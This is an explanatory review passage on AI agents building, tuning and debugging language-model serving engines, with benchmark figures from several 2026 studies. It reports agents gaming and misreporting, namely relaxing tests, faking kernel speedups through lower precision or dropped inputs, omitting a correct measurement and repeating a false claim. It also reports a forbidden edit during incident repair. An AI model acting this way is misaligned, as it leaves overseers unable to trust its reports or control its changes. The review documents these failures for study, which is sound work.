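The new matrix kernels read 8-bit weights instead of the original 16-bit ones, which halves the weight data, and do the normalisation and additions in the same pass. The agents also moved next-token selection into the recorded CUDA graph, so the GPU no longer waits for the CPU to choose each token.

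A very small model leaves unusually large room for this kind of work. At 16 bits, Qwen3-0.6B occupies about 1.2 GB, so an H100 could read its weights about 2,800 times per second. Mini-sglang generated tokens at about a fifth of that rate. It served the larger Llama-3.2-1B slightly faster, at 629 tokens per second, which suggests that reading the weights was not the main constraint. The agents sped up the Llama model by a similar factor, to 1,966 tokens per second. With an 8-billion-parameter model, reading the weights alone takes almost five milliseconds per step, so removing a few hundred short kernel calls would save a much smaller share of the time.

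Xu and colleagues also tuned vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM for the same single-request task, and the best evolved engine was 2.81 to 3.10 times as fast as these three. That implies the production engines ran at roughly 630 to 690 tokens per second, little faster than unmodified mini-sglang. The tuning included 8-bit modes and prompt lookup, but the selected settings kept 16-bit weights on all three engines and used lookup only on TensorRT-LLM. The agents' own 8-bit kernels gave a speedup that an operator couldn't get by changing settings. Production engines are built to serve many users at once, though, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the evolved engine under that kind of load.

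### How speculative decoding was nearly lost

Speculative decoding speeds up generation only if each checking step yields more tokens than the number of ordinary steps that could run in the same time. An agent first considered it in session 5. In session 10 of another chain, a checking step yielded 1.9 tokens but took as long as 2.2 ordinary steps. Speculative decoding would have made that engine about 14% slower, so the agent was right to decline it.

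Other chains rejected the idea because of mistakes. Two simulated prompt lookup with a script that compared each drafted token with the token one position too far along in the answer. Nearly every draft looked wrong as a result, and the script estimated a yield of about 1.0 token per step. A correct simulation gave 2.30. Several chains also reported incorrectly that the test interface didn't allow an engine to produce more than one token at a time, and later sessions read this claim and repeated it. One agent correctly measured 2.07 tokens per step in session 13 but left the number out of its report, and its successors went back to the false claim.

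Speculative decoding first worked in session 14 of one Opus chain and session 16 of another. It needed a rule for when to draft, kernels that handle several tokens at once, and new cache management, and none of these is useful without the others. The rule about keeping slower engines mattered here because the chain that later produced the best engine fell from 3.19 to 2.37 in session 18, when its agent left a half-finished attempt in the code.

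The chain that had succeeded in session 14 then shared its design with its two partners, and both had speculation working one session later. The partner with the half-finished attempt repaired it, adopted the successful chain's rule for when to draft, and kept its own faster kernels. Both partners ended up faster than the chain they had copied from (6.28 and 5.83, compared with 5.50).

No GPT chain built a working version. On Llama-3.2-1B, two of three Opus chains built one without any exchange, in sessions 13 and 14. Four independent successes are too few to show how long such a change usually takes, but all four came after more than 20 hours of allotted time, much longer than the server benchmarks allow.

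### VibeServe: engines from an empty repository

*VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a whole engine from scratch, rather than start from a good one such as mini-sglang. The user supplies the model, a slow but correct implementation of it, a program that checks accuracy, a benchmark of the expected traffic and a description of the hardware.

VibeServe divides the work between two loops. In the planning loop, one agent keeps a list of open issues, a file of long-term notes and the history of every version that passed the tests. It chooses one issue and hands it to the implementation loop, where one agent writes the code, a second checks its accuracy and looks for cheating, and a third profiles it and suggests the next step. Each starts with a fresh context, because an agent that judges its own work may relax the tests to get a difficult change accepted. The notes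 distinguish ideas that don't suit the workload from ideas that merely had a bug, a distinction that some of the SEIS reports lost.

The first test of VibeServe, published in May 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a setup that engineers have spent years tuning existing engines for. After 60 iterations over 25 hours, VibeServe's engine matched vLLM's throughput and time per output token at four request rates, and its time to first token was within 5% of vLLM's. Its throughput was 5% higher than SGLang's. The run cost about $744 at list prices.

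The agents had a good deal of help. VibeServe includes a library of 82 reference files that explain serving techniques, distilled largely from the source code of vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. When Kamahori and colleagues removed the library, throughput stalled at 1,100 tokens per second, compared with about 10,000 for the full system. A single agent that did all the jobs reached only 617. They later repeated part of this test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for 15 rounds:

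| Version of VibeServe | Tokens per second after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7,374 |
| Without long-term notes | 5,698 |
| Without the issue list | 4,395 |
| Without the reference library | 1,156 |

Each figure comes from one run, but the library's effect is large and appeared with both models. The agents wrote new code but drew much of the knowledge in it from the engines they were competing with.

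### Unusual models, workloads and hardware

VibeServe's largest gains came from rare combinations of model, traffic and hardware. Developers of general engines spend little time on these because their engines have to work for everybody.

| Model and task | Hardware | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, chat | Four AMD MI300A | SGLang, which agents had adapted and tuned | 2.33 |
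| Qwen3-32B, code editing | H100 | vLLM with speculative decoding | 2.0 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B, questions that share a long prompt | L4 | vLLM | 3.45 |
| Moonshine, live speech recognition | L4 | vLLM with a plug-in | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, output in a fixed JSON format | MacBook | Plain decoding | 2.6 |
| Show-o2, image generation | MacBook | PyTorch | 6.27 |
| Show-o2, image generation | H100 | PyTorch | 1.27 |

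Olmo-Hybrid shows how tailoring an engine to its workload can help. Some of the model's layers keep an ordinary KV cache, while others compress everything read so far into a single state of fixed size. In the test, 20 requests share their first 32,768 tokens and then differ. To reuse the shared part, an engine needs a copy of the state from exactly the point where the requests diverge. One vLLM setting saves a copy every 80 tokens, which fills the L4's memory, and the other saves one only at the end of each prompt, which is past that point. vLLM therefore processes the shared text again for every request. The agents knew where the shared text ended and saved the state there.

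For code editing, VibeServe's engine accepts the old file along with the request and uses it as the draft for speculative decoding. The standard engines cannot accept a draft with the request.

The baselines explain part of these gains. PyTorch is easy to beat, and no standard engine supports Show-o2. Released versions of SGLang could not run the 397-billion-parameter model on the AMD chips, so agents first had to get it running.

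Kamahori and colleagues repeated three of the tasks three times each, a check that SEIS lacks. Every run beat its baseline, by factors of 4.8 to 6.7 for Olmo-Hybrid, 2.5 to 4.6 for speech recognition and 2.1 to 2.3 for JSON. The agents can evidently repeat their success on these tasks, but the gains vary considerably.

### EngineTailor: a small engine for each target

*EngineTailor* (Qin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small, complete engine for one model, device and workload. The first one, for Qwen3-4B, has 3,300 lines of Python, compared with 416,000 in SGLang and 684,000 in vLLM by the same count. A manager agent picks a bottleneck, and worker agents try to remove it in separate copies of the engine. A program that the agents can't edit then reruns the tests on the whole engine before accepting a change.

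Whole-engine tests often reversed conclusions drawn from testing single parts. In a robot-control model, a new attention kernel was 1.5 times as fast when tested alone but added 57 milliseconds to the full run. A normalisation kernel for Qwen3-4B failed its separate check but passed the whole-engine test and cut decoding from 18.0 to 13.6 milliseconds per token.

Qin and colleagues tested whether a small codebase helps by having GPT-5.6 Sol work on Qwen3-4B in both EngineTailor and SGLang. Five attempts to improve SGLang cost about $81 and produced no accepted gain. Spending the same amount on EngineTailor, the small engine, made prefill 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast for short prompts and 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast for long ones.

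This comparison favours EngineTailor. The gains are relative to its own earlier prefill code, which had not had the years of tuning that SGLang's had. The $81 also excludes about $69 that the agents had already spent to catch up with SGLang in decoding, and the cost of preparing the first engine. Comparing the finished engines gives a better idea of the benefit. With a 4,000-token prompt, EngineTailor's decoding took 24% less time per token than SGLang's, and its prefill took 6% less time. SGLang was still faster for Llama 3.1 8B with 16 simultaneous requests, at 4,171 tokens per second against EngineTailor's 3,465.

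People also worked with the agents in five of EngineTailor's seven projects. In the Qwen3-4B project, agents made all the changes after the starting engine was ready.

### Do agents work better in a new engine?

Kamahori and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, giving the same agents the same amount of time to improve an existing engine or write a new one. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 worked on SGLang and on a new engine, both serving Qwen3.6-35B on eight AMD GPUs. About 25 hours after the first measurement, the new engine produced 1,375 tokens per second and the improved SGLang produced 815.

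Agents in SGLang made steady progress on single operations but failed at changes that involved several components. In the new engine, agents rewrote a whole layer of the model as about ten kernels, which cut the time per step from 27 to 11.5 milliseconds. In SGLang, separate components handle the pieces of a layer, and the agents mostly fused kernels in pairs, for gains of 6–7% each. Speculative decoding also succeeded only in the new engine. Checking one drafted token made a step 1.25 times as long there and 2.6 times as long in SGLang. Since such a step yields at most two tokens, even perfect drafts would have slowed SGLang down.

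With the 397-billion-parameter model, the new engine was 1.37 times as fast as SGLang after agents had worked on each for 105 hours. But SGLang was ahead between about hour 50 and hour 72, so an experiment that ended in that period would have favoured it. Both comparisons used AMD hardware on which SGLang didn't run at first, which removed much of its head start.

An existing engine helps when its design already suits the task. On the Olmo-Hybrid workload, agents that started from vLLM matched the from-scratch result in about half the time. For speech recognition and image generation, which the existing engines didn't support, the agents wrote most of the new code outside those engines. Agents can succeed with large engines, despite EngineTailor's five failures with SGLang. In RSIBench-Infra, they improved official recipes for existing engines by a median factor of about 1.3.

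### Specialised engines when the traffic changes

A specialised engine can depend on details that its user never meant to hold constant. Kamahori and colleagues tested VibeServe's finished engines on changed traffic. The last column gives each engine's speed relative to vLLM, which used speculative decoding in the Llama and code-editing tests.

| Engine | Traffic | Speed relative to vLLM |
|---|---|---|
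| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten new combinations of length and load | 0.96 to 1.03 |
| Code editing | Original | 2.32 |
| Code editing | C++ instead of Python | 3.24 |
| Code editing | Four requests at once | 0.71 |
| Code editing | No predicted text supplied | 0.31 |
| Olmo-Hybrid | Original | 3.06 |
| Olmo-Hybrid | Requests arrive one second apart | 2.47 |
| Olmo-Hybrid | Shared text half as long | 0.65 |
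| Olmo-Hybrid | Answers of 256 tokens instead of 128 | No request finished |
| Olmo-Hybrid | 8 requests instead of 20 | No request finished |

The Olmo-Hybrid engine hung when it received eight requests because it was waiting for a full batch of 20, the number its benchmark had always sent. The agent had treated that number as a requirement, though neither the model nor the hardware made it one. A benchmark with varying numbers of requests would have exposed the fault early. One SEIS engine had a similar weakness. It was 2.39 times as fast as mini-sglang on the visible workloads but only 0.77 times as fast on the hidden ones, because longer inputs exceeded the sizes for which it had recorded CUDA graphs.

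Specialisation doesn't always make an engine fragile. The Llama engine stayed close to vLLM everywhere, and the speech engine was faster than vLLM under all six changes. But an operator can't tell from an engine's benchmark score whether it is fragile.

The choice of correctness test matters as much. Qin and colleagues examined a Llama 3.1 8B engine that agents had built from scratch with the VibeServe project's software. The engine used reduced precision by default and had passed its own accuracy checks. It chose the same next token as its 16-bit version in 124 of 128 cases, or 96.9%. EngineTailor's 98% requirement would have rejected it, while a limit as loose as the one in SEIS would have accepted it. In *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (2026), Kamahori and colleagues argue that the hard part is now defining what counts as correct and fast, rather than writing a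 specialised system. Their results support this, since the agents passed the tests they had but failed under conditions that those tests left out.

### The cost of owning an engine

Most of VibeServe's runs cost between $90 and $744. The new engine for the 397-billion-parameter model cost $3,289, compared with $2,725 for the SGLang version with equal agent time. Kamahori and colleagues assume the hardware costs $8 an hour, so a fully used server that is 1.37 times as fast saves about $2.16 an hour. These savings would cover the extra $564 in about 11 days if the traffic stayed the same and the engine needed no upkeep.

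Kamahori and colleagues did not measure how hard their engines are to maintain. The new engine for Qwen3.6 has 14,000 lines of code that only its operator uses, while the work on SGLang added 4,100 lines to a codebase that many other people test and repair. A new model or GPU may require the operator to rebuild a specialised engine, or at least retest it. EngineTailor's agents reused some work from one target on another. For example, an attention method developed for Llama raised Qwen3-4B's throughput by 14% with 16 simultaneous requests. Each transfer still had to pass the new target's tests.

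MetaInfer, the system described in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), has agents adapt an existing engine to new models and chips instead of building a new one. Its developers chose this approach because production engines already contain the complex machinery that a live service needs. It seems the better choice for a common model on common hardware, since VibeServe took 25 hours to match vLLM in that setting. A new engine makes more sense where the standard ones run badly or not at all, provided the operator can describe the traffic well enough to test for it.

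## Working records and tests of agents that diagnose slow or failing servers

Most operators keep their existing engine and need to know why it has slowed down or stopped working. In July 2026, engineers on the SGLang project described how they use agents to diagnose these problems, and several research groups have tested agents on recorded faults or on faults in running systems. In the best recent result, an agent's first answer named the faulty component in 89% of cases. Repairing faults in a running system is harder. Nearly all of these tests use ordinary web services rather than GPU servers.

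### Procedures written for agents

An experienced SGLang engineer knows how to launch each model, which log to read first after a crash, and which kernel names in a profiler's output belong to which part of a model. An agent starts every session without this knowledge. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* describes how the project now stores it in skills. A skill is a written procedure in a file called SKILL.md, usually with scripts the agent can run. It covers when to use the procedure, what to check beforehand, which commands to use for measurement, how to choose the next step and what evidence to hand over.

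A skill also lists conditions under which the agent must stop. For example, SGLang sometimes hands an image-generating model to another library, and a profile of that run would measure the wrong software. The agent has to check the log for this switch and discard the trace if it happened.

### From a slow server to a line of code

Suppose SGLang seems slow at serving Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, on two B200 GPUs. The agent first decides which model, number format, workload and latency limits every test will use. It then searches for the best launch settings for SGLang and for each competing engine. The *llm-serving-auto-benchmark* skill, from the public directory skills.sh, requires the same test requests for every engine and keeps failed settings in the results. If SGLang is at most 1% behind the best engine, the agent has no reason to change the code. In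 InferenceBench, a search over settings beat every agent, so it makes sense to run one first and then require any patch to improve on well-chosen settings.

If the gap is larger, the agent records a trace with PyTorch's profiler. To keep prefill and decode separate, an agent following skills.sh's *llm-torch-profiler-analysis* sends two artificial loads. One has a 4,090-token prompt and a one-token answer, and the other has a one-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. If the slow workload is known, the agent uses its prompt and answer lengths instead. It runs ten warm-up steps and then records five. The prompts must differ because the prefix cache would make prefill appear to take almost no time if a prompt were repeated.

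A script turns the trace into three tables:

- The kernel table gives each kernel's share of GPU time, how often it ran and, where possible, the line of Python that called it.
- The overlap table separates the time a kernel ran alone from the time it ran alongside other work, and estimates whether more of the work could run at once.
- The fusion table compares the sequence of kernels with a catalogue of fusions that already exist in SGLang, other engines and kernel libraries.

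Finding the source line that launched a kernel is difficult when the engine replays recorded CUDA graphs, because the Python code doesn't run again. For a more reliable answer, the agent takes one trace with graphs off to find the source lines and another with them on to get realistic timings.

A second skill then splits the trace into passes through the model, and each pass into layers. Some models alternate between different kinds of layer, and only one kind may be slow. The agent can now work on a specific kernel sequence in a specific layer. It checks the catalogue before proposing a new fusion, because the right one may already exist but be switched off. After patching the code, it repeats the original benchmark and tests the model's accuracy. The workload has to stay the same throughout, or the agent might solve an easier problem.

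### Why a busy kernel need not be the bottleneck

LMSYS warns that agents easily mistake the kernel with the most GPU time for the cause of a slowdown. Suppose a matrix kernel runs for 5 milliseconds while the GPUs exchange other data for 6, and the next operation needs both results. Making the matrix kernel twice as fast saves no time, because the next operation still waits 6 milliseconds for the exchange. The overlap table is meant to show such cases. A busy kernel may also be close to the hardware limit, or look busy only because the trace includes start-up work.

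Some delays arise outside the time kernels spend running. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang* describes a case where varying context lengths could make the engine compile a new kernel for nearly every request. SGLang's maintainers changed the code so that one compiled kernel accepts any length. With 384 simultaneous requests, throughput rose by 26.75% and mean TTFT fell by 36.25%, although no calculation had become faster. SemiAnalysis credits the maintainers with this work and doesn't mention agents. An agent that looked only at the kernel table could miss such a problem.

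### Changes that SGLang has merged

LMSYS reports its largest language-model gain for Qwen3-Next on four H100s. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to add up their partial results in every layer, an operation called an all-reduce. The profile showed that the all-reduce dominated prefill time because SGLang was running it separately from the surrounding work. The patch switched the model to a fused version from the FlashInfer library.

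| Qwen3-Next on four H100s | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 5.49 | 9.41 |
| Mean time to first token | 456 ms | 168 ms |

The change came with accuracy tests on general knowledge and school mathematics. Throughput rose by 71%, so the average GPU time per request must have fallen by about 42% (1 − 5.49 ÷ 9.41). By Amdahl's law, speeding up an operation that took less than 42% of the time couldn't have saved that much, so the result supports the diagnosis. The fused kernel came from an existing library, and the main task was finding that this model needed it and making it work there.

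Other merged changes also removed obstacles outside the kernels. On a DeepSeek-V4-Flash deployment, the router tokenized each prompt to look for cached text, and the engine then tokenized it again. Removing the duplication cut TTFT on an idle server by about 29% for 60,000-token prompts and 41% for 125,000-token prompts. A fast kernel already existed for a Cohere mixture-of-experts model, but the model couldn't use it because SGLang didn't yet implement the required rules for choosing experts. Adding them raised throughput by 26% on chat and 21% on summarisation.

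When agents improved only a kernel, the whole service sped up less than the kernel did, as in the kernel benchmarks. LMSYS describes one change that made a group of copying operations in a video model 2.03 times as fast, but the complete request only 1.02 times as fast.

These examples are all successes. They show that the workflow can produce changes good enough to merge, but LMSYS doesn't report how many attempts failed, how much engineers had to correct, or how long the same work would have taken without an agent. Engineers also wrote the skills, set the targets and reviewed the patches, so the examples don't show how much the agents themselves contributed.

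### One model writes and another reviews

For risky or long tasks, SGLang's engineers use two models. Claude Code first turns the request into a plan with acceptance criteria and tests. Then, in each round, it makes a change, commits it and writes a summary. A Codex reviewer checks the summary, the evidence and the state of the code. The loop continues until these checks pass, even if Claude Code declares the task finished.

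The reviewer needs to check whether the agent made a kernel appear faster by using less precise arithmetic than the baseline, calling the kernel through a lighter wrapper, or dropping the input sizes on which it was slower. The agent may also have tested a path that the live service doesn't use.

A cheaper arrangement gives one Codex agent the whole task, including the checks. LMSYS notes that this agent may drift from its goal or stop too early unless the stopping conditions are explicit. LMSYS hasn't published a comparison of the two arrangements on the same tasks. The best outside evidence that a separate reviewer helps is the reliability of KDA's kernels in FastKernels. But KDA had a planning stage as well as a second model as reviewer, so the review may not account for all of that reliability.

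### One engineer with up to nine open tasks

LMSYS's *Infer-forge*, published in August 2026, describes how one engineer supervises several such agents. The system is internal to a company and built around SGLang, but it is separate from the official SGLang project. Before an agent starts, the engineer agrees on a written contract that sets out the goal, scope, success conditions and required evidence. The agent may then work for hours or days on setup, coding and testing while the engineer defines other tasks or reviews finished ones. People decide whether to accept the results and release them.

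The engineer created 90 tasks between April and July 2026, and 86 of them have usable start and end times.

| Month | Median time a task stayed open | Most tasks open at once |
|---|---|---|
| April | 10 hours | 2 |
| May | 14 hours | 2 |
| June | 20 hours | 6 |
| July | 28 hours | 9 |

The fourfold rise in open tasks does not mean that output rose fourfold, because tasks also stayed open longer. The average number of open tasks equals the rate at which new ones start multiplied by how long each stays open. The median task stayed open 2.8 times as long in July as in April, so the number open could have risen by about that much without the engineer starting tasks any faster. A task also counts as open while it waits for a GPU or for the engineer. LMSYS does not claim that every task finishes faster, and does not compare the results with the same engineer working without agents.

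The record does show that one person can keep a large project organised this way. To speed up DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the engineer coordinated 38 tasks covering short and long prompts, low-latency decode and high-throughput decode. One decode task stayed open for nine days while others continued. The project produced four configurations, one for each kind of load, and a record of seven approaches that didn't reach the release. Such a record is more informative than a list of merged patches because it can stop a later agent from repeating a failed idea.

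The stored history also helped with diagnosis. An earlier version of SGLang's benchmark tool had ignored the reasoning text that some models stream before their answer, which distorted TTFT and output counts. A later agent found the record of this error, so nobody mistook it for a slower engine. In another task, a kernel seemed to be 5.7% faster than its comparison. The team rejected it after further checks showed that threads were interfering with one another and corrupting individual values, even though the summary statistics looked normal.

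### Crashes, hangs and incidents

When a server fails outright, the symptom gives a first clue to the cause. According to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), which analyses failures reported by users of open-source models, crashes mostly come from the software environment or its configuration. Hangs are rarer, and communication between GPUs caused 8 of the 19 in the study.

SGLang's engineers handle such incidents by capturing the failure and replaying it elsewhere. skills.sh's *sglang-prod-incident-triage* contains the blunt instruction "Do not start with profiling", because a profile is useful only once the agent knows that the problem lies in the computation. The agent works in this order:

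1. Collect a snapshot of the live server without changing anything. It includes health checks, settings, queue lengths, cache use and latency figures.
2. Save the request that triggers the fault, or the dump that the server wrote when it crashed.
3. Start a clean copy of the server and replay the request there.
4. If the fault returns, choose a specialised tool for it.

The snapshot can rule out many causes. If TTFT is high and requests spend most of that time in the queue, the server probably lacks capacity. If the queue is short, the agent should look at prefill or the steps around it. A server can pass a basic health check while its queue keeps growing, so the agent needs both the health check and the queue length. Working from a read-only snapshot and a separate copy reduces the risk that the agent will disrupt the live service.

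What happens after the replay depends on the fault:

- **Crash.** GPUs work in parallel with the CPU, so an error message often appears well after the kernel that caused it. The crash skill records the inputs to each kernel call, which lets the agent examine the failing call later.
- **Hang.** The agent collects the position of each process in the code, to find the one that stopped taking part in a joint operation.
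- **Memory exhaustion.** Another skill reads the start-up log and works out how much memory the weights, the KV cache and the CUDA graphs take, and how many requests fit in the rest.
- **New fault after an update.** The agent writes a test that fails only when the fault is present, then uses a standard tool to search the project's history by repeated halving. Among 1,000 changes, about ten tests are enough to find the one responsible.

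These are instructions, and skills.sh gives no figures on how often agents succeed with them. The best evidence on success rates comes from tests on other kinds of software.

### How well agents find faults in web services

Large web services often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. A fault in one can cause errors in others, and root-cause analysis means finding the original fault.

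*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 recorded incidents from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and ITBench. The agent receives measurements, logs and records of requests from before and during each fault, and ranks the components most likely to be at fault. Codex put the right component first in 87.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and in 85.6% with the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best statistical method did so in 38.9% of cases, and a random ranking would do so in 5.5%.

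General coding agents also beat agents designed for this job. On three mid-priced models, the purpose-built agents averaged between 16% and 53%, while even a single call to the model with a prepared package of evidence averaged 65%. In one incident, an inventory service became unreachable. It produced no errors because it received no requests, but the shopping-cart service logged refused connections. Codex compared all the measurements from before and during the fault, read the logs and identified the inventory service as the cause. A purpose-built agent chose a fixed procedure that didn't include reading logs, and it wrongly blamed the shopping-cart service.

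A skill that prescribes a fixed procedure can make an agent skip the decisive evidence. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures as optional guidance, but they haven't tested this.

A fast diagnosis can also be inexpensive. GPT-6.1 Sol, querying the data with SQL, took 45 seconds per case and was right in 85.6% of cases in its first full run. The most accurate configuration was right in 88.9% of cases, but took 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents per case. Giving the models more time to reason raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

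An agent can name the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it, in which case an engineer who acts on the answer is relying partly on a guess. Across the 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026), GPT-5 did this in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another.

### From diagnosis to repair

Testing whether an agent can repair a fault requires a running service rather than a recorded incident. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of running services and gave them 90 problems, one at a time. A language model graded each diagnosis against a checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100. Programs then checked whether the service had recovered. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 72.6% of the faults and repaired 75.6%, and did both in 60.7% of its runs.

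Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it 22–62% of the time, either by applying a familiar remedy or by trying again when their first attempt failed. Agents get too much credit for such repairs on weak tests. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that just keeps restarting components would pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in the older ITBench.

Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis and repair was 28.2% on 13 problems with hardware faults or several interacting causes, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Claude Code and Stratus, a purpose-built agent, blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. Harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system also lowered every agent's diagnosis rate, because agents tended to pursue the first oddity they noticed.

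*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task continuous. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at once, and the agent gets a stream of unsorted alerts instead of a description of the problem. It runs every two minutes and has at most 110 seconds to act. The agent earns a third of a point for linking alerts to a fault, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for repairing the fault in time.

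The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. A set of fixed rules without any language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, and across all the main runs, agents completed every stage for only three faults. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but made two useless configuration changes and a forbidden edit, so it was too late when it tried the correct remedy of returning to the previous version.

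| | Bi and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Recorded incidents | Running service, one problem at a time | Running service, about 60 overlapping faults |
| Strongest models tested | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Best diagnosis rate | 89% | 73% | 49% |
| Best repair rate | Not tested | 79% | 2.4% |

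The scores in the last column fall so sharply for several reasons. Each fault lasts only 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent gets between two and six chances to repair it. Tian and colleagues also used cheap models, which cost less than $8 per run. When they gave one of the agents only five faults, in a somewhat different setup, it handled 16.7% of them completely, compared with none in the full test. Newer models would probably do better, but these agents found causes far more often than they fixed them in time, which is a reason to let agents diagnose incidents before trusting them to make repairs alone.

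### Wrong answers from a healthy server

A serving engine can also give bad answers while running at full speed. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of five inference engines in which more than 35% of 929 bugs caused no crash. SemiAnalysis describes an SGLang fault that a throughput test alone would have missed. The engine was putting cached data in the wrong places, and it found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long shared text. After the repair, it found all 128.

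*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 17 real faults of this kind in vLLM and SGLang. In one, vLLM ran every layer of Gemma 3 with a restricted form of attention that only some layers should use. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

Ekka runs the same prompt through the faulty engine and through a slower program that is known to be correct, and compares the results inside the model. The two programs divide the work differently, so an agent first matches their components and writes code to put the outputs in the same format. Small differences are normal at low precision. Ekka therefore calculates

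error ratio = distance(engine, exact result) ÷ distance(correct program at low precision, exact result),

where the exact result comes from running the correct program at full precision. A healthy component has a ratio near 1. In a nine-fault subset, faulty components had ratios from 3.1 to more than 1,000. The diagnosis names the first component after which the ratio stays above 1.5.

Ekka, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could name three suspects per attempt. It identified the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, and at least once in five attempts in 88% of cases. Two general coding agents with the same model did much worse. Ekka cost about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four open faults that the engines' developers then confirmed.

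Ekka's result differs from the finding that general agents beat purpose-built ones, probably because the purpose-built agents for web services restricted which evidence the model read, whereas Ekka produces evidence that the model wouldn't otherwise have. On the nine-fault subset, removing the tools and worked examples that help the agent align the outputs cut Ekka's single-attempt accuracy from 84% to 39%. Newer models might be able to align and compare the outputs without that help, but Gu and colleagues didn't test them.

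The method needs a correct program to compare with and a difference that appears every time, so it is poorly suited to scheduling errors, failing hardware and servers that are only slow. Shen and colleagues list straggler mitigation (dealing with one slow machine that holds up the others) among the areas where language models remain largely untried. For these faults, operators have SGLang's written procedures and a few merged examples, but no measured success rate.

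## Reports from companies that run live services

Companies that sell access to language models can test an agent's changes on real customers' traffic, whereas benchmarks only approximate that traffic. Their reports need careful reading because each company chooses which results to publish and rarely reveals how many attempts failed or what its engineers would have achieved without agents. OpenAI, Google and Meta have put agent-written code into production and published some of the gains. The company a2sys, which serves open-weight models, has published a controlled comparison of two ways of running the agents.

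### GPT-5.6 Sol on its own service

OpenAI provides the clearest example of a model improving the service through which it is sold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, had helped improve four parts of the serving stack.

| Part of the stack | What GPT-5.6 Sol did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Analysed production traffic, found causes of imbalance, tested new routing strategies and tuned the rules | A "dramatic" cost reduction, with no figure |
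| Kernels and the order of operations | Rewrote production kernels and found work to skip, do in advance or run in parallel | Serving costs down 20% |
| Draft model | Ran hundreds of experiments and supervised the training | Token-generation efficiency up more than 15% |
| Configuration | Generated and tested settings for each kind of workload | No figure |

OpenAI has to balance load inside each copy of the model as well as between machines. The serving engine divides every step among several GPUs, among the model's expert sub-networks and among the cores of each GPU. Each step ends only when its slowest part finishes, so an uneven split at any level leaves hardware idle.

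The kernel work covered the whole forward pass, the computation that turns the tokens so far into a prediction of the next one. Even when every kernel is fast, a GPU can lose time moving data or waiting for another operation to finish. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, another GPU language that the company maintains, and had built tools such as FpSan to check them. The 20% figure combines the rewritten kernels, the changes to the forward pass and other kernel improvements by the same model. OpenAI doesn't say how much came from faster kernels and how much from removing the waits between them.

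In FastKernels, by contrast, agent-written kernels changed the speed of language-model serving by at most 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol could reorganise the whole computation, while the agents in FastKernels replaced operations one at a time in engines that many outside engineers had already tuned. OpenAI's kernels may also have had more room for improvement to begin with, but the company hasn't published how close they were to the hardware limit.

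A larger draft model predicts the main model's tokens more accurately but takes longer to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol tested changes to the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started the training, monitored it, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

A modest improvement in guessing can be worth a lot. Suppose the draft model proposes three tokens per pass, and the main model accepts each with probability *a* until the first rejection. The main model always adds one token of its own, so a pass yields on average

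1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ tokens.

Raising *a* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the yield from 2.53 to 2.95 tokens (17%), provided drafting takes no longer. OpenAI doesn't publish its acceptance rates or define "token-generation efficiency", so this calculation shows only that a gain of about 15% is plausible. The better draft model speeds up GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers, including those it generates as an agent.

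OpenAI's engineers had relied on broad rules for configuration because there were too many combinations of settings to test. The best settings depend on the length of prompts and answers, the number of simultaneous requests and how much of each prompt is already cached. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed these properties for each workload and searched for settings to match. An ordinary search program might have found many of the same settings, as one did in InferenceBench, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

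The price of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence about these gains because other changes also made the model cheaper to use. OpenAI trained it to finish tasks with fewer tokens. The program that runs its agents adds new messages only at the end of a conversation and always lists the available tools in the same order, so the server can reuse its cached work. The program also limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default. OpenAI describes these as design choices and doesn't credit GPT-5.6 Sol with them.

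### An earlier gain with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave no figure for load balancing in July, but it had given one in April for a narrower change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the engine used to split each request on a GPU into a fixed number of chunks and share these among the cores. Codex analysed several weeks of production traffic and wrote new rules for splitting the work, which made token generation more than 20% faster.

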